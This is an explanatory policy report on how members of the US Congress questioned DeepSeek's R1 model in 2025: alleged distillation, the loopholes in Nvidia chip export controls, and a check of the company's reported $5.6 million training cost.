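# Congressional questioning on DeepSeek, distillation and AI chip export controls in 2025

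## DeepSeek, American chip rules and the committees involved

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on reasoning tasks and had reportedly cost far less to build. In hearings, letters and an investigation over the following months, members of the United States Congress asked whether the company had copied American models, how much it had spent, which American chips it had used, and whether the US rules meant to keep such chips out of China had failed.

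### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and still runs it. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, owns it. In April 2025 the House's select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) alleged that the company's ties to Chinese government interests were "significant". According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee based this on corporate filings that it read as joining DeepSeek and High-Flyer in an "integrated ecosystem" with state-linked hardware distributors and Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. Some members claimed more than ties. Eight days earlier, Representative Haley Stevens (D-MI) had said that the Party itself developed DeepSeek, according to Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025), an unofficial record of a House Science subcommittee hearing.

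DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, with a technical report that put the cost of the computing at about $5.6 million. It released a free chatbot app on 10 January 2025 and the R1 model ten days later, on the day of President Trump's second inauguration. By 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The same day Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which Fortune (2025) described as the largest one-day drop for any US company. Investors feared that good models might now need fewer chips. But a month later, Nvidia's biggest customers, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, still planned to spend as much as $320 billion on AI and data centers.

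Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the House Science subcommittee in April that DeepSeek's best models matched American models from mid-2024, which put them about eight months behind. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, based the figure on V3, which scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. The gap looks shorter for R1, which came out four months after OpenAI released a public preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

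Officials in Washington first reacted with a mix of alarm and doubt. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer (D-NY) called the release "a wakeup call that Congress desperately needs", according to the law firm Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). President Trump also spoke of a wake-up call. Senator Mark Warner (D-VA), vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?", but added that the US had to think about how to keep its most advanced models from China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). NASA and the Navy barred the app from their devices. In April, Fist complained that none of this should have come as a surprise, since DeepSeek had published its research and its reliance on American chips was publicly known.

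### Chips, training and distillation

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* puts their number in the millions or billions. Training means finding good values for these numbers, and inference means running the finished model to produce answers.

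Training and inference both use AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. They have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference can run on far fewer chips, and the limit there is often how fast a chip can read from its own memory. American officials wrote rules about all of these properties at various times, and Nvidia designed its products for China to fit those rules.

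R1 is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The steps improve its answers in mathematics and programming but also make them longer, so a reasoning model needs more computing power for inference than an ordinary chatbot. V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and no government can recall the model once thousands of people hold copies.

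Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. Unauthorized distillation is doing this in violation of the terms of service or access limits of the company whose model produced the outputs.

### The chip rules from 2022 to May 2025

Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China must apply to BIS for a license, and BIS has reviewed most such applications with a "presumption of denial". Some lawyers regard that as a bar in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor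 Chips* (2026). BIS maintained in 2023 that it could still approve sales case by case under that presumption. A chip described as "banned" in the 2025 hearings was therefore usually one that needed a license its seller could not expect to get.

| Date | Step | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | The US government notifies Nvidia of a new license requirement | The A100 and the forthcoming H100 need a license at once |
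| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first general rule on AI chips | From 21 October, chips above limits on both computing power and link speed need a license |
| March 2023 | Nvidia brings out the H800 | The chip stays under the link-speed limit and needs no license |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS revises the rule and drops the link-speed test | The H800 needs a license, from 23 October |
| November 2023 | Nvidia announces the H20 | The chip falls under the revised limits and needs no license |
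| 2 December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lose access to a key component |
| 13 January 2025 | BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule | A worldwide licensing system is to apply from 15 May |
| 9 April 2025 | The US government notifies Nvidia about the H20 | The H20 needs a license |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws the Diffusion Rule | The worldwide system never comes into operation |

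The earliest restriction applied to the products of one company, Nvidia, which disclosed it in a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia could still handle A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility for a year, but this permission did not cover customers in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Because the H100 was not yet on sale, Nvidia was never able to ship it to a Chinese buyer without a license.

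The general rule came six weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives its purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced chips, run supercomputers and make its own advanced semiconductors. An AI chip needed a license only if it was powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, the threshold set out in Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). Nvidia could therefore avoid the license requirement by slowing a chip's links while keeping most of its computing power.

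It did so twice, with the A800 (a modified A100) and the H800 (a modified H100). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the speed of the H800's links as 400 gigabytes a second, while *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives 300. Both speeds are below the limit. The H800 appears to have gone on sale in late March 2023. *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists it beside the October 2022 rule, as if it had appeared immediately, but a footnote cites a news report of 21 March 2023. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* counts nearly seven months between the chip's arrival on the market and the US decision to block it, which also puts its arrival in late March.

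The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023. It removed link speed from the test, kept the limit on computing power and added a limit on "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the density limit as a way to preempt future workarounds. The revised rule also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so Chinese firms could no longer buy through foreign subsidiaries. They could still rent time on someone else's chips abroad.

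On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products the rule covered. BIS had planned to apply the rule from mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on these chips were "effective immediately" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). The lawful H800 period therefore ended on 23 October.

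These seven months are the most important part of the chronology because DeepSeek trained on H800s. Export controls apply to exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip, so a chip that a Chinese firm bought lawfully in the summer of 2023 remained legal to own. DeepSeek existed for only about the last three months of this period, but High-Flyer could have bought H800s throughout. The two companies' other chip holdings were in dispute all year.

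Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was again a modified H100. It had fewer processing cores, which made it weaker for training, but it kept fast memory and worked well for inference. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defense forum in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit so that China could still do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia had already announced the H20, but the government did not require a license for it until sixteen months after her remarks.

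The memory controls of December 2024 did not stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, complete with its high-bandwidth memory. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) calls it critical to both training and inference at scale. The controls were aimed at China's ability to build its own AI chips, and the same package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities to the list of restricted buyers. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April, all from before the license requirement of 9 April. The Congressional Research Service dates the H20 control to May 2025, but Nvidia's date is the better one because the company had to stop shipping then. The H20 was therefore still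 on open sale to China when the House Science subcommittee met on 8 April, but it needed a license by the time the Select Committee published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a license | Position when R1 came out |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until 26 August 2022 | License required |
| H100 | Never | License required |
| H800 | Late March to 23 October 2023 | License required |
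| H20 | From its launch until 9 April 2025 | No license required |

BIS began licensing H20 sales later in 2025, and in January 2026 it moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with a different problem, the use of third countries to get chips or computing power to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) came out one week before R1. The rule sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries faced no license requirement, most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced American models whose developers do not publish them. The new administration dropped the rule two days before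 companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced plans for a replacement and directed enforcement staff to ignore the old rule in the meantime. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on diversion, the practice of moving a controlled chip from its declared buyer to a forbidden one, and warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. During the first four months of the DeepSeek debate, members were therefore arguing about export controls while companies did not yet have to comply with the most ambitious one.

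### The committees

Congress can change the chip rules by passing a law. Otherwise it depends on BIS to change them, and can influence the agency through questioning, funding and public pressure. Five committees handled most of Congress's work on DeepSeek, and their powers differ considerably.

The Senate Commerce Committee came first because it had a nominee to question. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, it questioned Howard Lutnick, President Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A Senate committee can press a nominee for commitments and decide whether to send the nomination to the full Senate for a vote. The House has no vote on nominees. The Senate Banking Committee handles export-control legislation and questions nominees for the top posts at BIS, including Jeffrey Kessler, who became under secretary that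 year.

In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee drafts export-control bills and oversees BIS, and Kessler testified before it in June. The Science Committee has a narrower remit. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (D-CA), said in April that it is responsible for federal AI research outside defense, which covers bodies such as the National Science Foundation but not chip licenses. Its research subcommittee nevertheless held the hearing most directly about DeepSeek, titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive".

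The Select Committee investigates, holds hearings, publishes reports and recommends policy, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. In 2025 its chairman, John Moolenaar (R-MI), and senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-IL), usually acted together. On 16 April they published their findings on DeepSeek and wrote to Nvidia requesting customer lists and correspondence within two weeks. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* also reviewed the bills then before Congress, all still in committee, including one from Senator Josh Hawley (R-MO) to ban all trade in AI technology with China. The Select Committee could produce evidence and headlines quickly, but its recommendations could take effect only through other committees or BIS.

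### Judging what members said

A statement about DeepSeek can be judged against what was public on the day it was made and against the evidence available by December 2026. A member who stated a rumor as fact in January 2025 was careless even if later evidence supported it, but a member who repeated the best public estimate was not careless, even if that estimate has since proved wrong.

At the April hearing, Brian Babin (R-TX), chairman of the Science Committee, cited reports that DeepSeek had used chips that the Commerce Department had banned from sale to Chinese entities. The description was accurate for the H800, which BIS had controlled for a year and a half by then, but it was misleading. A listener would probably have concluded that DeepSeek or its suppliers had broken the law, although selling an H800 was still legal in the summer of 2023.

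The speaker's role also matters. Members ask questions and make assertions, often with their constituents in mind. Witnesses such as Fist testify as outside experts, while a nominee has reason to agree with the senators whose votes he needs. A witness's careful estimate does not show that the members who heard it understood it.

Some apparent mistakes may be the transcriber's. In Hendrix and Lennett's transcript of the April hearing, Lofgren refers to DeepSeek's "B-3" model, plainly V3, and a passage about safety tests has "philanthropic" where the speaker almost certainly said "Anthropic". The transcript includes a request that readers consult the official video before quoting from it.

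## The first reactions in the Senate: DeepSeek as an export-control failure

At his confirmation hearing for Commerce Secretary on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick told the Senate Commerce Committee that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and got around the chip rules. On 3 February, Senators Elizabeth Warren (D-MA) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) wrote to him and instead put most of the blame on the Commerce Department, for leaving a gap in its rules, and on Nvidia, for selling chips through it. Better enforcement is the remedy if DeepSeek got its chips by cheating, but it would not have stopped sales that the rules allowed.

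### What Lutnick told the Commerce Committee

The hearing ran for just over three hours, and DeepSeek took up only a few minutes of it. Senators spent far more time on broadband subsidies, tariffs and fisheries. Axios (2025), which had a reporter in the room, noted how few policy specifics came up. The exchanges below follow Rev's *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, an unofficial transcript. Its wording of Lutnick's most serious accusations matches press reports from the same day. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the charge of theft, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) quoted the remark about Nvidia's chips. The official text is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-207*.

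| Senator | Subject raised | Lutnick on DeepSeek | Senator's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deb Fischer (R-NE) | Chinese threats in technology markets | It relied on Meta's open platform and on "tons of" Nvidia chips | "I look forward to working with you, sir." |
| Todd Young (R-IN) | Leakage of American research to adversaries | It was cheap because of what it had "taken", "stolen" or "leveraged" | "Indeed." |
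| Ted Budd (R-NC) | How to win the AI race after DeepSeek | "They stole things, they broke in, they've taken our IP" | "Thanks for that." |
| Eric Schmitt (R-MO) | Distillation, then competition among American companies | Nothing specific | "Look forward to working with you" |
| John Curtis (R-UT) | Doubts that the model was cheaper and better | "It's easy to be cheaper if you steal it" | "Right." |

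All five are Republicans. None of them asked Lutnick how he knew, and neither did any Democrat. Andy Kim (D-NJ) mentioned DeepSeek in passing while asking about support for American manufacturing. Edward Markey (D-MA) seemed to allude to it when he said that the Chinese were getting in "without paying the price" that Silicon Valley had paid. Markey apparently accepted the low cost, which Curtis had doubted about 45 minutes earlier.

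Lutnick's complaint about Meta was his weakest because it described no wrongdoing. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models so that other developers can download them and build on them. DeepSeek openly did this with two of the six small models it released alongside R1, and built the other four on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek said it built R1 itself on its own V3 model. The export rules did not forbid any of this. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced two weeks earlier, covered only weights that a developer keeps private. Lutnick could have argued that American companies should stop publishing their models, but that would have been a criticism of Meta rather than DeepSeek.

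Lutnick was right that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips, which the company had disclosed in its technical report on V3. But he added that "they found their ways around it", which Bloomberg Law took as a suggestion that DeepSeek had evaded export controls. The chip DeepSeek had named was the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China without a license until October 2023. Nvidia, rather than DeepSeek, had arguably found a way around the rule by designing the H800 to fall below the limit. Budd's question had described the model as "allegedly trained on a batch of export compliant older generation semiconductors", but Lutnick did not address the word "compliant", and Budd did not press him. Whether DeepSeek also had chips that it could not lawfully buy was an open question. Bloomberg's report of an American inquiry into possible purchases through Singapore came out after the hearing.

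The charge of theft had more support, although the evidence was thin that day. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI and Microsoft were looking into whether DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's information, and users had seen the chatbot identify itself as ChatGPT. That identification is poor evidence, because the web is full of ChatGPT's output and any model trained on web pages may pick up the name. The companies' suspicion of unauthorized distillation was more serious, since this breaks OpenAI's terms of service and one can reasonably call it taking something. But it differs from breaking into a computer network, and Lutnick offered no evidence that DeepSeek had done that. The evidence that the Select Committee published in April concerned misuse of OpenAI's service.

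Theft also cannot fully explain the price, although copying may have helped. Distillation can save a developer money on data and failed experiments, but the developer still has to run thousands of chips for weeks, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was an estimate of that computing cost.

Lutnick wanted to back export controls with tariffs. Without them, he told Budd, the controls were "like a whack-a-mole model", with China finding a new way around each time. That largely fits the history of the rules, since Nvidia had brought out a new chip for China after each restriction. But Nvidia is an American company and was acting within the law, and a tariff on Chinese goods would not have stopped it from selling the H800. Tariffs might give Washington some leverage over Beijing, for instance to make it act against smugglers, but Lutnick did not explain how that would work, and no senator asked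 him to.

Budd went on to ask about the risk of reverse engineering and how Lutnick would protect American intellectual property. Lutnick answered by talking about Chinese applicants who register names resembling American trademarks. Budd then pointed out that a hedge fund was behind DeepSeek and asked whether the release could have been a bet against American shares, "perhaps even a short sell play on our markets". Lutnick said he did not know but agreed it was worth looking at. Neither man offered any evidence beyond DeepSeek's ownership and the fall in share prices.

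Schmitt came closest to an explanation when he said that DeepSeek might have used distillation, which he described as asking an American model "a million questions" and copying what it had learned. The description was fair for someone speaking without notes, and he said repeatedly that distillation was only a possibility. He hoped for a "Sputnik moment" that would push the United States toward innovation and away from regulating its own AI companies. He used his remaining time to ask about competition, so Lutnick did not have to say whether distillation was the theft he had in mind.

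Only Curtis openly doubted DeepSeek's claims about itself. "Color me skeptical", he said of reports that the Chinese had built something cheaper and better. He also called the model "TikTok on steroids", a phrase his office repeated in its press release. The comparison concerned the Chinese Communist Party's influence over Americans who use the app, not how DeepSeek had built the model. But he immediately accepted the nominee's claim of theft.

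### The written questions

Senators had until the end of the next day to send written questions, and Lutnick had until 1 February to answer. The best question about DeepSeek was a written one from Jerry Moran (R-KS). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Moran noted that the company said it had trained its model on less advanced chips. He wrote that this "challenges the convention" that chip controls will slow China's development of leading AI models. Nobody had raised that doubt with Lutnick at the hearing. But Moran ended by asking only whether Lutnick would work with him on a path forward. Lutnick replied "Absolutely" and said he shared the priority. When Moran asked which loopholes he saw in the current rules, Lutnick named none and pointed to a review that Trump had ordered.

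The Democrats did not mention DeepSeek in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), although several asked about BIS, the agency that would have to respond to it. Maria Cantwell (D-WA), the committee's senior Democrat, asked what would happen to the AI Diffusion Rule. She also cited former Secretary Gina Raimondo's complaint that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier but twice as many license requests. Lutnick called proper funding "critical" but would not predict what would happen to the rule. John Hickenlooper (D-CO) asked which reforms Congress should make to the 2018 export-control law, and Lutnick again deferred to the review.

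Lutnick made sweeping claims about DeepSeek's guilt but committed to almost nothing on export-control rules. The committee scheduled its vote on his nomination for 5 February, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senators Agree, Howard Lutnick Will Refocus Commerce Department on American Innovation* (2025), and the full Senate confirmed him on 18 February.

### The Warren-Hawley letter

Warren and Hawley had not taken part in the hearing. In their four-page letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted, they quoted Lutnick's promise that "when we say no, the answer's got to be no" and added, "We agree." But their account of the chips was very different from his. They wrote that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" and called this conclusion "beyond dispute".

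They argued that DeepSeek needed a large stock of advanced American chips to train its model, and that a loophole in the 2022 rules let Nvidia keep selling such chips to China. By their account, the Biden administration tried to close the loophole, but Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied for a delay, which Chinese companies used to stockpile H800s while smugglers brought in the more powerful H100s. They concluded that if the government had acted promptly and enforced its rules, DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively".

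The loophole was real, since Nvidia only had to slow the H800's links to other chips to stay outside the 2022 rule. The senators cited good evidence for this, a Reuters report of 21 March 2023 on the H800.

The senators then wrote that the H800 and H100 "are currently prohibited" in China and that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire them". This is correct for the H100, which Nvidia never had permission to sell to China without a license, but the senators said only that DeepSeek had "possibly" used H100s. For the H800 it is wrong, or at least badly put, because they applied the law of 2025 to purchases that a Chinese company could lawfully have made between late March and 23 October 2023. They plainly knew this, because they blamed the loophole in their next sentence. Perhaps they meant that a sensible rule would have barred the sale. A hurried reader would still conclude that DeepSeek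 had bought contraband, and members of both chambers went on describing its chips as "banned" for months.

The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge. Warren and Hawley claimed that chipmakers "wrangled a delay in the correction rule for over a year". Only a year and ten days passed between the original rule and the revision of October 2023, so a delay that long would mean BIS had the correction ready almost as soon as it published the original. The H800 did not go on sale until late March 2023. The senators' source is a New York Times article about the chipmakers' campaign, published on 5 October 2023, twelve days before the revised rule. The companies certainly lobbied, and they had an interest in more months of sales, but it is unknown how many months the lobbying gained them. BIS also needed time to find a better test than link speed and to get other agencies to agree to it.

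The senators were probably right about stockpiling. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, and the simplest explanation is that the company or its owner, High-Flyer, bought them while the sales were legal.

Warren and Hawley wrote that industry had shipped "tens of thousands" of restricted chips to "shady brokers" in Singapore and elsewhere, who then smuggled them into China. They cited a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation and an October 2023 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who later testified at the House Science hearing. Chip smuggling was well documented by then, but it had not been established that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. On that point, the senators relied on the Bloomberg report that American officials were looking into it. They also wrote as if the chip companies had knowingly supplied the brokers, which is a much more serious accusation than failing to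 check on customers.

Warren and Hawley also made smaller mistakes. They dated the controls on high-bandwidth memory to December 2023, a year too early. They called the AI Diffusion Rule a "proposed" rule, although BIS had issued it as an interim final rule with a compliance date in May. In a footnote, they dated an article about Lutnick's hearing to 1 January, four weeks before the hearing. These mistakes do not damage the main argument, but the one about memory chips matters somewhat because it makes the government look quicker to act than it was.

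The senators also made four requests:

- Strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia wanted the new administration to weaken or drop.
- Restrict the H20, on the grounds that computing power for running models matters at least as much as computing power for training them.
- Require American companies to find out who their customers really are, so that front companies cannot buy for blacklisted Chinese firms.
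- Add the Chinese memory maker CXMT to the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign buyers.

The senators wanted BIS to hire senior staff with no previous ties to industry, and they gave Lutnick until 18 February to reply, which turned out to be the day the Senate confirmed him. The administration restricted the H20 in April. In May it withdrew the Diffusion Rule instead of strengthening it, and later in the year it began licensing H20 sales, a decision Lutnick defended.

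### Did a badly written rule produce R1?

The best evidence that the 2022 rule was badly written is that BIS dropped its link-speed test a year later. That test had allowed exports of the H800, the chip DeepSeek later said it had trained on. This explanation does not depend on spies, smugglers or stolen secrets, and everything in it was public by the end of January 2025. It explains DeepSeek's access to chips much better than Lutnick's account does.

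The 2022 rule was a partial failure. Slower links between chips make a large training run harder, but DeepSeek's engineers coped with them, so the added difficulty is a weak defense of the rule.

A more serious objection is that Warren and Hawley did not show that failures of export controls had "resulted in" DeepSeek's breakthrough, as they claimed at the start. Any Chinese company with the money could buy H800s during those seven months, but only DeepSeek produced R1. Those chips or similar ones were necessary, but far from sufficient. Their later and more careful claim, that DeepSeek would probably have trained R1 less effectively under a better rule, is easier to defend, but it still depends on what DeepSeek would have done instead. Chinese buyers had been free to import A100s until August 2022, and Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. With those, DeepSeek might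 have produced a weaker model, or much the same model some months later, and nobody can say which with any confidence.

Moran drew almost the opposite lesson from the same facts, that controls may not slow China down. R1 is weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell. The model shows what a capable Chinese company could do with permitted chips, but it is little evidence of how that company would have fared under a rule that kept such chips out.

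### Other early moves

On the day of Lutnick's hearing, Hawley also introduced a much blunter bill, which would ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China, along with joint research and American investment in Chinese AI. Its premise was that Chinese AI in general depends on American technology, expertise and money. DeepSeek did depend on American chips and partly on published American research, but as far as anyone knows it did not depend on American money, because High-Flyer had paid for its work. The bill's ban on imports would not have stopped DeepSeek from building R1, and critics warned that it could make it a crime for Americans to download the model. The bill was still in committee in mid-April.

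In late January, the leaders of the Select Committee, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, made a narrower request. They wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, asking the administration to consider controls on the H20 and similar chips. Like Warren and Hawley, they assumed that Chinese developers were succeeding with hardware that fell just outside the rules. That assumption was sound for the H800, but the H20 was mainly useful for inference, so controlling it would mostly limit how widely DeepSeek could run its models and how much it could do next.

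In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Darin LaHood (R-IL) introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek's app off federal government devices. They were worried about Americans' data reaching the Chinese government, a concern that applied whether DeepSeek had stolen, bought or invented its technology. Their bill was also in committee in April. In December 2025, Congress adopted a narrower ban in the annual defense authorization act, which barred DeepSeek's AI from Defense Department systems.

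## The House Science hearing and the $5.6 million training cost

On 8 April 2025, the research subcommittee of the House Science Committee questioned four outside experts about DeepSeek. The most useful exchange concerned the $5.6 million that the company had reported for training V3. This was a plausible estimate of the computing cost of one training run, and DeepSeek had said when publishing it that the figure excluded earlier research. Some members nonetheless took it as the full cost of DeepSeek's success, and one dismissed it as a Chinese Communist Party falsehood.

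### The hearing

Jay Obernolte (R-CA), who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force the year before, chaired the hearing. House Science Committee Democrats' *DeepSeek* (2025) lists four witnesses. Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Gregory Allen runs the AI center at CSIS and used to work on AI strategy at the Defense Department. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University. The fourth was Tim Fist.

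Sixteen members asked questions, eight from each party. Only Babin, Jim Baird (R-IN), Mike Kennedy (R-UT) and Rich McCormick (R-GA) raised how DeepSeek had built its models or what they had cost, and none of them spent his whole five minutes on it. Suhas Subramanyam (D-VA) said he was impressed by what the model could do for its cost, but then asked whether China had overtaken the United States.

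Six of the eight Democrats criticized the administration's cuts to research and science agencies. McCormick, a Republican, said the cuts worried him too. Obernolte asked mainly about the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures and about his own bill to give researchers shared computing resources. Several members asked about the privacy of Americans who use the app. Stevens began with a few questions about who funds Allen's think tank.

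The Democrats raised research funding, which is part of the committee's business, but members left little time for the technology in the hearing's title. TechTarget quoted Lofgren, who accused the administration of "actively sabotaging" American leadership in AI.

The exchanges below follow Hendrix and Lennett's transcript. In her prepared statement, *DeepSeek*, Stevens (2025) called R1 "a Chinese developed model", which is milder than her spoken claim about the Communist Party.

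### What members heard about the cost

Babin said he wanted to separate fact from fiction and asked Thierer, "Did DeepSeek develop its models for just $5.6 million?" Thierer replied that people believed so, but that DeepSeek would not share the exact numbers and there was "no way to verify" the estimate. He was only partly right, because although DeepSeek had not disclosed its total spending, it had calculated the $5.6 million itself and published the number of GPU-hours it used for V3 and the price it assumed for each one.

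Babin then asked Allen about DeepSeek's chips, but Allen asked to go back to the cost first. He compared DeepSeek to a drug company, which has to pay for "all the clinical trials that didn't work" as well as the one that did. He believed the $5.6 million figure for the successful run, but put the infrastructure and experiments behind it "in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars", which is a very wide range. Babin then returned to his question about chips.

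Kennedy acknowledged that DeepSeek had reportedly trained its model "at dramatically lower costs" and asked Fist what this meant for American policy. Fist started to say that the company had reported a cherry-picked number, but Kennedy interrupted, saying sarcastically that it was "shocking" that "the Chinese Communist Party are not going to tell us the truth". Fist answered "Indeed", then called the efficiency very impressive.

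Kennedy was wrong on the evidence he had, because the number came from a company's technical paper and Allen had already told the subcommittee that he believed it. Fist could have corrected Kennedy. "Cherry-picked" was also a harsh word for the number, since the company had listed its main omissions.

McCormick said China had built DeepSeek's model "very cheap, less than 10 million is what they said", but added that the real cost was probably different. He compared the figure with the price of an Indian moon mission, which he put at about $74 million, and concluded that America had a problem with costs. The two figures aren't comparable because the mission price covers building and flying a spacecraft, whereas DeepSeek's figure leaves out most of the cost of developing the model. McCormick also asked whether a country that copies can ever take the lead, and Thierer answered that some Chinese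 innovation was genuine.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. It assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Fist's written testimony estimated about 2,000 chips running for three months. The reported hours would keep 2,000 chips busy for only 58 days.

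The $2 is a notional price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It therefore paid no rent for the run, but it or High-Flyer had to buy the chips. At $1 an hour the run would cost $2.8 million, and at $4 it would cost $11.2 million. Even the higher figure is far below the hundreds of millions that people associate with leading American models.

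The number of hours is more important, and Thierer was right that outsiders could not audit it. They could check whether it was plausible, though. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

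6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this total by 2.788 million GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is ordinary for a large training run.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar answer using general formulas for training costs. It predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million reported. Its dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a price below DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour, so DeepSeek's price was not suspiciously low.

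Neither check proves that DeepSeek told the truth. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because the company published them, but outsiders have only the company's word for the amount of training text. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, the run would have cost about $11 million, which would not change the argument much.

### The cost of R1

The $5.6 million was for training V3, not R1, the model that alarmed Washington. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and its January 2025 paper on R1 gave no figure for the computing this took. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left the figure out because it would show that the company had more chips than it had acknowledged.

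DeepSeek supplied the number in September 2025, five months after the hearing, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*. The company put the cost at $294,000, its first estimate for R1, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows where the figure comes from:

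| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples | Not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

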